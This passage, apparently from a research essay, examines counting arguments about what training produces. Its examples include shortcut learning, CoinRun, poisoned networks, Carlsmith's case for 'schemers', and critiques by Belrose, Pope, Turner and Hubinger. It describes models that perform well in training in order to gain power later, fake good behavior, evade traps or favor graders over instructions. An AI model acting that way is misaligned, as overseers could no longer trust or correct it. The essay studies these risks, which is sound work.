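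Figures like this depend heavily on how "the same behavior" is defined. By the scaling that Scherlis and Belrose measured, a cutoff 100 times stricter would reduce the probability by a further factor of about 10³¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. They also say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the true volumes. Comparisons between similar networks are more informative. A poisoned image classifier again had a smaller volume than an ordinary one, although its volume was larger for much of training and fell below the other's only when the poisoned network began to overfit.

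They think the strongest version of the volume hypothesis is probably false. In that version, training samples parameter settings exactly in proportion to prior volume and fit. But within a single low-loss region, gradient descent moves much faster along steep directions than along flat ones, so it does not sample the region evenly. They find it more plausible that a region's volume roughly determines how likely training is to land in it.

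### When the simplest rule is a shortcut

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on data that several different rules fit perfectly. The images showed simple objects that varied in color, shape, scale and orientation. In training, these four cues always changed together, so any one of them was enough to get every label right. Every object in the first class might be, for example, a small red triangle at one angle. The researchers then tested the networks on images in which the cues disagreed.

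The networks relied almost entirely on color. Two of the three types scored near 100 percent when color determined the right answer and about 33 percent, chance level for three classes, when any other cue did. The third type also strongly favored color but learned a little of the other cues.

Four cues with three values each give 81 kinds of image, and the training data fix the labels for only three. The other 78 can have any labels, so about 1.6 × 10³⁷ rules fit the data perfectly. If training had sampled uniformly from these rules, it would almost never have returned one based on a single cue. Volume in parameter space predicts a simple result much better than a count of rules does, but the result is still an exploit if the designer wanted the network to recognize shapes.

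Scimeca and colleagues estimated each cue's complexity from the size of the smallest network that could learn it:

| Cue | Weights needed |
|---|---|
| Color | 1,200 |
| Scale | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 |

The experiment compared the cues' volumes by taking a network that used one cue, moving its weights a certain distance at random, and retraining it on the ambiguous images. Networks that began far from a color solution still ended up using color, while those that began near a solution for another cue gradually switched to color as the distance grew. By this measure, color had the largest region, followed by shape, scale and orientation. Shape and scale are in the opposite order in the table, so complexity does not fully explain this ranking. The measure also includes the effects of training, because it depends on where training leads and not just on how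 many settings use each cue. A second test, along paths of settings that all fit the data, also found that color solutions took up more room than orientation solutions.

When ethnicity, gender and age predicted the labels of face photographs equally well, the networks relied most on ethnicity and least on age. A designer who wanted to classify people by age would have got a wrong and discriminatory shortcut.

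The results for the poisoned networks and the color rule are compatible, because simple solutions take up more parameter space in both experiments. Labeling new house numbers correctly takes one consistent rule, while a poisoned network needs a long list of exceptions. In the color experiment, the simple rule is the wrong one if the designer wants the network to classify by shape. More training data of the ordinary kind tends to eliminate poisoned networks, because they mislabel new images of that kind. It would not eliminate the color rule, which labels all such images correctly.

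A rule that looks simple to a person can still take up little parameter space. Huang and colleagues trained networks to separate red and blue points that lay on rings. When the gap between the inner rings was wide, the networks found the circular boundary. When the gap was narrow, any circle had to pass so close to the points that a small change in the weights would misclassify some of them, and the networks instead drew irregular boundaries around individual red points.

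### Moving the coin in a few levels

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) found the same kind of shortcut in an agent trained to play the game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only when it reaches a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" both earned full reward. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

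A success rate alone can hide this failure, because many coins lie in the agent's path. In the replication described in *CoinRun* (2023), the agent picked up the coin in 59 percent of levels, but a program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 56 percent.

Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2 percent of levels made the agent much better at pursuing the coin, and higher percentages helped more. If an agent that runs right still hits the coin by accident in half of those levels, it loses only about 1 percent of its reward by ignoring the coin. But a filter that discarded any agent after one failure would almost certainly remove it within 1,000 levels, since an agent that fails in one level out of 100 has only about a 4 in 100,000 chance of passing them all. Reinforcement learning does not discard agents after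 one failure, but a small, steady difference in reward can have a similar effect over a long training run.

Moving the coins ruled out "go right" as a perfect strategy but left countless others. For example, an agent could fetch the coin in the particular levels it trained on and run right everywhere else. No one had to rule out these strategies one by one, presumably because each has to distinguish familiar levels from new ones and so takes up very little parameter space. Training needed only enough information to decide between a few simple candidates. That is far less information than is needed in Marklund and colleagues' first theorem, which assumes that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other.

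The new examples do not have to cover every case. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20 percent of each level learned to find coins anywhere.

The two percent figure does not hold in general, however. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and it learned to go to that corner. When they instead placed the cheese at random within an area around the corner, the agent kept using location as a guide until the area was quite large. When the area is small, going to the corner still brings the agent close to the cheese, so the penalty for the wrong goal is probably low.

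In another maze, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89 percent of the time, again following color rather than shape, though we can't tell from the reward whether the designer wanted yellow things or lines.

### Evolution and the arrival of the frequent

Evolution searches a space with the same kind of imbalance, because many genetic sequences can produce the same physical form. In *The Arrival of the Frequent*, Schaper and Louis (2014) simulated evolving populations, including RNA molecules, whose sequences determine how they fold. Most sequences fold into a small minority of the possible shapes. The time a population took to discover a shape was roughly inversely proportional to that shape's share of all sequences. Common shapes could therefore take over a population before fitter ones appeared.

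Suppose mutation produces a slightly useful form once in 10,000 births and a much fitter form once in a billion. A population with 100,000 births per generation will produce the slightly useful form about ten times per generation, but the much fitter form only once in 10,000 generations. Natural selection can act only on forms that have appeared, so the slightly useful form will usually have spread through the whole population before the much fitter one appears.

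This is good evidence for the search claim in one setting, where the search settles on something useful before it has seen the best solutions. Everitt and colleagues' maximizer, by contrast, finds the highest-scoring state even if there is only one. More time or a larger population makes an evolutionary search behave more like the maximizer. The relationship with frequency also weakens when partial progress earns a score, as in Stimpson's experiments with sorting programs.

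Common forms are not necessarily exploits. For example, Watson and Ficici's spinning robots did reach the light. MAP-Elites, the algorithm behind the collection of robot gaits, reduces the bias toward common forms by keeping rare ones as well, but it still has to find each form first.

### When ease of reach matters more than volume

Volume is most useful for predicting which solution training will find when several have the same score. When scores differ, gradient descent can move toward a better solution through regions of almost no volume. For example, it finds working language models, although random weights would almost never produce one. It also reached a poisoned network from every starting point that Huang and colleagues tried, once the loss rewarded wrong answers on the second set of examples. The small volume of these networks kept ordinary training away from them only because the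 ordinary loss did not favor them. Small volume therefore does not keep training away from an exploit that earns a higher reward than honest work, provided that training can find a path to it.

The path training takes can affect which solution it reaches, even when the network and the data stay the same. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained networks on colored digits, where color was a shortcut and the digit's shape was the reliable feature. The networks learned color quickly, and shape became dominant only later. Smaller batches, which make each training step noisier, reduced the reliance on color. Batch size does not change the volume of parameter space any solution takes up, so volume alone cannot explain the difference.

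Li and colleagues also prove, in a simplified model, that training on all the data at once favors the shortcut in the long run, while training on small batches favors the reliable feature. The proof assumes that separate parts of the network handle the two features without affecting each other. Real networks may not divide so neatly, but the results of the batch-size experiments are consistent with the proof.

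A shortcut can even win when it scores worse than the intended rule. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, overlaid textures on photographs of ten kinds of object and varied how often the texture matched the object's label. They then tested the networks on images in which object and texture disagreed:

| Texture matches label in training | Network names the object | Network follows the texture |
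|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 31% | 7% |
| 25% | 24% | 29% |
| 50% | 15% | 56% |
| 75% | 9% | 75% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

In the 75 percent row, a network that always followed the texture would have got a quarter of its training labels wrong. The pure texture rule was therefore not among the best solutions, however much parameter space it took up, yet the networks mostly followed it. This is probably because textures are easier to learn than objects and training stopped before the networks had learned much more. Moving the coin in 2 percent of levels worked in CoinRun, but a similarly small share of counterexamples would probably have done little here.

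Unreliable textures also protected the networks only briefly. Park and colleagues continued training the networks from the first row on images whose texture strongly predicted the label. After one pass through these images, the networks followed the texture in 83 percent of the conflicting cases, and after 48 passes they followed it in all of them.

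## Counting arguments about scheming and misaligned goals

Researchers detected the unintended solutions in the color and coin examples as soon as they changed the test. A model that understood it was in training might be much harder to catch. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) uses the term "schemers" for models that would perform well in training in order to gain power later. He puts the chance of getting one at about 25 percent if ordinary methods produce a model that pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation and is somewhat more capable than a person. He bases a substantial part of that estimate on a counting argument.

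### Carlsmith's strict and hazy arguments

Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during an episode, roughly the period over which training pushes the model to do well. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of model that would earn high reward:

- one that wants gold coins, as the developers intended
- one that wants something training never distinguishes from them, such as round gold objects
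- one that wants the reward itself
- a schemer, which wants something in the longer term and collects coins because good performance helps it gain power

Models that are not schemers need fairly specific goals to earn high reward, but a schemer might want paperclips, staples or happiness for all time, since power would help it get any of them. According to the *strict counting argument*, high-reward schemers therefore outnumber high-reward non-schemers, so training will probably produce a schemer.

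Carlsmith does not give this version the most weight. It works if training is equally likely to select any high-reward model, but the four kinds differ in ways that might affect which kind training selects. If Bob's neighborhood has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Bob may still eat Mexican food every night because he likes it better. A large imbalance can also be easier to overcome than it looks. Suppose there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal (a ratio Carlsmith made up), and each step of training could halve the space of goals. A hundred extra steps would cancel the imbalance, and training a very large model may take more than a million steps.

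Carlsmith gives more weight to a *hazy counting argument*. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. The argument still depends on how many goals lead to scheming. Carlsmith would not argue the same way about a model that performs well because it wants the laboratory's staff to get raises, since hardly any goals lead to that motive. He calls the hazy argument unprincipled and informal, and worries that he may find it persuasive only because people around him take scheming seriously. It also gives no ratio, so someone who accepts it could put the probability of scheming at 5 percent or at 50 percent.

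Both versions assume that scheming is a good strategy for a wide range of goals. Carlsmith doubts this in places, because training keeps adjusting a model even while it schemes, so the goal it is trying to protect may change anyway. He compares this to someone who stacks bricks for a million years to earn money for charity while a machine rewires their brain to stack bricks better. Scheming might still work for a goal that such changes wouldn't undermine, such as AI gaining power in general. But that is a much more specific goal, and each such restriction shrinks the class of schemers.

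### Red barns and round gold objects

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a broader version of this argument in the online resources for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI might pursue something its developers never trained it to pursue because there are many ways to perform well in training. In their example, an AI that learned to paint a barn red might have come to like smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colors, and most likely has a mixture of such preferences. These would all produce a red barn in training but could lead to very different behavior in a smarter AI with more control over its surroundings.

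Yudkowsky and Soares divide the possibilities differently from Carlsmith. A barn painter that likes bright colors isn't scheming, because it never considers how its performance might bring it power. Carlsmith would count it as a non-schemer, like the model that wants round gold objects, while Yudkowsky and Soares count it as misaligned. So misaligned goals could be the majority even if schemers were rare.

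Their main evidence is that evolution "trained" humans to reproduce, yet most people have little interest in donating to sperm and egg banks. In an online poll of more than 1,500 people, about half would not pay a dollar for a million children to carry one of their chromosomes, the genetic equivalent of nearly 22,000 offspring. The book's resources advise against taking the poll too seriously. Even a perfect poll would describe only one outcome of one optimization process. Like the classic gaming anecdotes, it would show that such a mismatch can happen, but not how often.

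### Power-seeking as a count over goals

Another counting argument compares what agents with different goals would do. Alex Turner and colleagues (2021) proved in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* that, in certain environments, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions. Suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and then choose among nine others. For any ten different rewards, 90 percent of the ways to assign them to the ten outcomes put the highest reward on an outcome that requires staying on.

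The figure depends on treating every arrangement as equally likely. Training might favor rewards that place a high value on shutting down when asked, and weighting all arrangements equally would miss that. The figure also depends on how the analyst describes the outcomes. If the agent could shut down at nine different moments and the analyst listed each as a separate outcome, the two options would be equally good on average. Marklund and colleagues rely on a related assumption that the values of different outcomes are independent.

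In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow finds that an agent with random desires would lean toward choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and give it more choices later. He does not find a general lean toward the other strategies usually listed, such as acquiring resources. He concludes that these tendencies at best weakly support the idea that superintelligence would probably be catastrophic.

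Turner has since rejected this style of reasoning altogether, and in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024) he describes two of his own papers as irrelevant counting arguments. He objects that counting the functions with some property doesn't show that training will probably produce one. Repairing the argument would require estimating how much of a network's parameter space leads to scheming, which is much harder. Turner adds that rejecting one argument for expecting scheming doesn't show that scheming is impossible.

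### A parallel argument that networks must overfit

The best-known attack on Carlsmith's argument is Belrose and Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), which Turner read in draft before writing his post. It applies the same reasoning to *overfitting*, where a network learns its training examples but fails on new ones. A network that generalizes has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs, so there are "more" overfitting networks. By this reasoning, training should produce one, but in practice networks usually generalize.

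Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers in an experiment by Caballero and colleagues. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³⁰'¹⁰⁰'⁸²⁸, possible tables of answers. The network trained on 992 problems, and about 10⁴³⁰'⁰⁹⁶'⁵⁶¹ of the tables give the correct answer to all of them.

Belrose and Pope report that the share of these tables with more than 50 percent accuracy on new problems was too small for their software to compute, but one can estimate it by hand. A random answer has a 1 in 19,999 chance of being right, about 50 million new answers have to be right, and there are roughly 2¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ways to choose which ones. The share is therefore around one in 10¹⁸⁵'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ if the test covers every remaining problem. Picking at random among the tables that fit would almost never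 produce one that generalized, yet the trained network did generalize.

The counting argument also implies that larger networks should generalize worse, because they can represent more bad functions. Belrose and Pope point out that wider networks usually generalize better, at least when researchers adjust the initial weights and learning rate to suit the width. To show that networks can represent the bad functions, they cite Huang and colleagues, who found poisoned networks all around the good ones. They conclude that the probability of scheming emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

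The parody refutes the strict argument if that argument counts functions and gives them all equal weight, but it doesn't show how likely scheming is. Replying on the Effective Altruism Forum in February 2024, Matthew Barnett agreed that the strict argument is very weak and the hazy one weak, but objected that weak evidence is still some evidence. He also thought it was too early to put the probability of scheming as low as 0.1 percent, since developers might accidentally reward AIs that scheme. Belrose answered that a negligible amount of evidence can fairly be called "no evidence".

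Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares counting arguments about AI with a creationist argument. Creationists calculate that nearly all sequences of amino acids are useless and conclude that evolution could not have found a working protein. They overlook that selection keeps small improvements and that working proteins resemble one another. The human proteins for seeing red and green are about 96 percent alike, so evolution could make one by modifying the other. Gyges argues that people who expect doom because the space of possible minds is vast make the same mistake, since developers start from human data and existing systems.

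This objection works well against anyone who reasons from all possible minds, but Carlsmith already accepts most of it. He compares the crude counting argument to a claim that nobody could build a car because most arrangements of car parts are not cars. His strict argument is about which model training will pick once it has found models with high reward. If they all earn the same reward, selection for reward cannot favor one over another. Evolution is a mixed precedent, because in the simulations by Schaper and Louis, populations often settled on common forms before fitter ones appeared.

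### Bertrand's paradox

Belrose and Pope trace both counting arguments to the principle of indifference. In 1889, the mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a famous problem for this principle. If you draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and then draw a chord (a straight line between two points on the circle) at random, how likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

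| How one picks the chord | When it is longer than a side | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Join two random points on the circle | The second point is on the third of the circle farthest from the first | 1/3 |
| Pick a random point on a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles | The point is on the inner half of the radius | 1/2 |
| Pick a random point inside the circle as the chord's midpoint | The point is inside a circle half as wide, which has a quarter of the area | 1/4 |

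Each method spreads probability evenly over a different quantity, and each calculation is correct. The answers differ because spreading probability evenly over midpoints spreads it unevenly over distances from the center. "At random" therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to draw the chord.

Counts of AI models have the same problem. If the four kinds of model in the gold coin example are equally likely, the chance of a schemer is 25 percent. Carlsmith's overall estimate is also 25 percent, but he does not derive it this way. If every possible goal is equally likely, the chance is close to 100 percent. Belrose and Pope add that one can get 50 percent for any event by dividing the possibilities into "it happens" and "it doesn't". They reject the principle of indifference outright and say it works for coins and dice only because people design them to be fair.

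Carlsmith responded that rejecting the principle of indifference outright causes problems in ordinary cases. If one of a town's thousand residents is a murderer and there are no clues, most people would give each resident a probability somewhere near one in a thousand, even though nobody designed the town to make the residents equally likely suspects. He thinks Belrose and Pope need to explain why spreading probability is sensible there but not for schemers. One possible answer is that people are natural units for counting suspects, while goals have no obvious units, since one can split "wants paperclips" into as many goals as there are kinds of paperclip.

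The philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed applying the principle of indifference only to variables that explain the others, which might save the argument about goals. If a network stored its goal in one place and had separate machinery for pursuing it, the goal would explain the behavior. One could then spread probability evenly over goals without doing so over functions, and the parallel with overfitting would no longer hold.

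Belrose and Pope do not accept Huemer's view, but they also doubt that networks work this way. Machinery that can serve any goal has to keep information that is useless for the current one, so training usually produces something more specialized. They see a goal as mostly a convenient description of behavior. Carlsmith replied that people represent some goals explicitly, as when someone buys a plane ticket because they want to go to New York, and that AI agents might do the same. He agrees that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if models had goals only in a loose sense.

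### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher whose earlier version of the argument Carlsmith cites, objected differently in the comments on the essay. He agreed that counting functions gives absurd results, but said he had never meant to count functions, and that one should count the algorithms or parameter settings that produce them. For a few data points on a straight line, countless functions memorize the points and only one is the line. But a huge number of programs compute that line, because one can take the shortest and fill the unused space with anything.

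In the addition example, if programs are 20,000 bits long and addition takes 2,000 bits, the other 18,000 can have any values, so at least 2¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ programs add correctly. A program that memorizes has to store 992 answers at about 14.3 bits each, or 14,173 bits, which leaves at most 5,827 free. Programs that add therefore outnumber those that memorize by at least 2¹²¹⁷³ to 1. By this measure, the overfitting argument fails because its premise is false, and the step from "more" to "probably" may be sound.

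Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, applied the same idea to goals in a later comment. A specification that begins "the goal is" and continues with random bits is shorter than one that names helpfulness. The random bits allow a vast number of goals, so counting goals and preferring short programs give much the same result. The size of the effect depends on how many bits it takes to name the intended goal. Carlsmith assumes for illustration that a large model has at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Picking one of 10,000 takes about 13 bits. If a non-schemer needed only those 13 bits, leaving the goal to chance would give schemers a 10,000-to-1 advantage, and any scheming machinery that took more than 13 extra bits would cancel it.

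Byrnes would reply that a very capable AI needs most of that machinery anyway. Long-term planning and an understanding of how to deceive people are improbable in a random network, but anyone arguing about advanced AI already assumes that it has them. Carlsmith expects schemers to have a different disadvantage, because they have to keep working out why good performance serves their goal and whether it is time to defect. He guesses that the burden of this extra reasoning outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal, but nobody has measured either one.

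The calculation for addition also shows a limit of the parallel between scheming and overfitting. A memorizing program needs another 14 bits for each new training problem, so more data makes such programs rarer. A schemer does not have to store the right answers, since it can work them out and has a reason to give them. More problems of the same kind would therefore not change the ratio of schemers to non-schemers.

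Turner was not persuaded that Hubinger's arguments had always been about parameter settings, since Hubinger had said that nobody understands parameter space well enough to count them. A commenter on Turner's post defended Hubinger, saying that the people best known for counting arguments do not endorse counts of functions. Belrose thought the correct calculation would use the probabilities with which developers set a network's initial weights. She would no longer call that a counting argument, because it would be an ordinary prediction from a base distribution. Existing measurements of parameter-space volume compare networks by accuracy or by the visual cue they use, so they can't yet show how much of the space schemers or other misaligned networks occupy.

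### What the failure of overfitting says about schemers

Carlsmith defends the hazy argument in a reply. Suppose a city has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, and we know only that Bob ate out on Saturday. Counting restaurants gives a 91 percent chance that he ate Chinese food, and counting cuisines gives 33 percent. Carlsmith would say only that the chance is hefty. Now suppose the city also has 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room, and we learn that Bob played golf last week. Anyone who guessed from the count that he saw a film would have been wrong. It isn't clear that this should change anyone's guess about what he ate on Saturday.

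On this view, it was reasonable to worry about overfitting before anyone knew how deep learning would turn out, and scheming could still be a problem even though overfitting was less of one than feared. Carlsmith accepts that the evidence from overfitting might apply to schemers if someone could name the preference that explains why training avoids overfitting. If Bob had sought out Mexican food in another city full of Chinese restaurants, that would be evidence about his dinner. Similarly, training might avoid overfitting because it favors some property that schemers lack.

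Belrose and Pope suggest one such property. Networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behavior dramatically on noticing a subtle sign that it could escape. Carlsmith answers that a schemer can also look consistent, because it pursues the same goal before and after noticing the sign. Another candidate is simplicity, but schemers may have the simplest goals. Carlsmith and his critics agree that direct evidence about what training favors would matter far more than any count. The restaurant analogy only partly supports him, because overfitting and scheming are both outcomes of the same training process, while a taste for golf has little to do with a taste for food.

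### Whether every reasonable weighting favors the wrong goal

A later exchange under the same essay, begun by a commenter reviewing it, is about whether counting the possibilities adds anything once they are weighted. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, nearly all guesses about its bias are wrong, but the bias is clearly close to 60 percent. The commenter thought the red barn argument was a faulty counting argument. It would suggest that moving a few of the coins in CoinRun should have produced another strange goal that fits the new levels, but the agent instead got better at pursuing the coin.

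A second commenter answered that nobody serious relies on equal weights, and that the argument claims the unwanted generalizations vastly outweigh the wanted ones under every reasonable description of what networks favor. The reviewer asked why this would not also rule out image recognition, speech synthesis and chatbots. Language models follow instructions in other languages even when their instruction training was in English, although countless other generalizations would have fit the English examples equally well.

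This is a good objection to the general claim that people don't get what they train for, but a weaker one to a claim limited to goals. Users can see at once whether a chatbot has followed an instruction in French, and developers keep what works, so the successes are partly a selected sample. The second commenter also did not calculate the weights under any description of what networks favor, so "every reasonable weighting" remains an intuition. But the examples show only that some wanted generalizations are common, and none involves a model that had both a reason and the ability to hide an unwanted one.

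Byrnes argues in his comment that the dispute depends on whether the model can scheme. If it can, he says, almost every goal is compatible with perfect performance in training. Scheming is far beyond the CoinRun agents, and he was unsure how well this argument describes current language models. If scheming were ruled out for other reasons, he would accept that counting arguments provide negligible evidence of doom. When a model cannot scheme, pursuing a wrong goal must directly produce rewarded behavior, and varied training can expose the goal.

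### How the argument about gaming differs

The argument that exploits are common and the argument that schemers are common have the same form. Each moves from the size of a set to a prediction about what a search will return, and each needs a measure. They differ in what happens when someone adds tests. Suppose 99 percent of the candidates that pass are exploits, and each new test rejects half of the remaining exploits but no intended solutions. Compare this with a set in which 99 percent are schemers that recognize every test and pass it:

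| New tests | Exploits among those that pass | Schemers among those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% |
| 5 | 76% | 99% |
| 10 | 9% | 99% |
| 20 | 0.01% | 99% |

When a search samples and filters, schemers and non-schemers have the same chance of passing, so the two chances cancel in the odds formula and the odds depend only on the base distribution. A mistake about the base distribution therefore matters much more for scheming than for exploits. Someone who starts with the wrong odds for exploits can correct them by checking a sample of passing answers against stricter tests, as researchers did for software patches and language models. The same check would find no schemers, whatever their true share was.

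The last column is an extreme case. Before a model understands its situation, training will penalize a long-term goal that leads it to sacrifice reward, just as it penalizes other mistakes, and Carlsmith sees this as a chance to remove such goals early. Developers can also set traps that look like opportunities to escape. If a schemer had an independent 1 percent chance of falling for each trap, 500 traps would catch it with a probability of more than 99 percent. Tools that read a model's internal states might distinguish schemers from other models without relying on behavior.

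Small differences in reward could also matter. Suppose a schemer's extra reasoning lowers its reward by 0.1 percent. In simplified training that multiplies each strategy's probability by its success rate, even a 2¹⁰⁰-to-1 lead for schemers would disappear after about 69,000 rounds. But gradient descent adjusts one model rather than reweighting a population, so it may find no small change that turns an existing schemer into something else. Carlsmith also allows that the difference in reward might be too small to notice among the other factors that affect the result.

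Most of the objections to counting schemers also apply to counting exploits. Bertrand's paradox applies because exploits can be a majority or not, depending on whether one counts edits, behaviors or probabilities. The parallel with overfitting applies because overfitting is itself a case of gaming. A table that gives the right answers to 992 addition problems and nonsense for all others has a perfect training score but fails the true objective. Such tables vastly outnumber the useful ones, yet training does not find them, so the search claim fails in this case.

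Doubts about whether networks have goals do not apply to exploits, because an exploit is a behavior and needs no goal behind it. Belrose and Pope themselves imagine a case of specification gaming by best-of-n selection, in which a hospital system generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a trained classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. They argue that generating more plans would lead the system to find ones that fool the classifier, such as having the staff clean the operating room forever and never operate, but would not make it scheme to avoid lawsuits.

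Because search is not a random draw, selection will find an exploit that scores higher than honest work, however rare the exploit is. Gaming therefore remains a danger even when the counting argument for it fails. Gyges raises the same objection to counting as reassurance, since selection can also find good solutions in an enormous space. The case for expecting scheming depends more on counting, since Carlsmith thinks the wide variety of goals that could motivate scheming underlies most of the other arguments for it. He also describes two arguments about the path training takes, which don't rely on counting alone. In one, a model happens to acquire a long-term goal that then leads it to scheme. In the other, turning the model into a schemer is the easiest way for training to raise its reward, partly because schemer-like goals are so common that one is likely to be close to the model's current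 goals.

Finding that most high-scoring solutions in one domain are exploits is weak evidence for either of these. Most of Prophet's plausible patches were wrong because the tests were loose and the system could write many small edits that passed them. Neither cause has an obvious counterpart in how a network acquires goals. Even for Prophet, the high share of wrong patches didn't predict which patch it would return, since it usually returned a correct one when it could write one.

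Frequent gaming by language models is more relevant, because it may change their goals. Further training of OpenAI's o3 strengthened its preference for the grader over human instructions. However, Carlsmith does not classify a model that pursues high scores for their own sake as a schemer. He expects such a model to respond to honest tests of its motives if developers reward it for doing so, though it might still fake good behavior when that earned more reward. A low rate of gaming would also be weak evidence against scheming, because a schemer that expected developers to look for exploits would have a reason to avoid using them.
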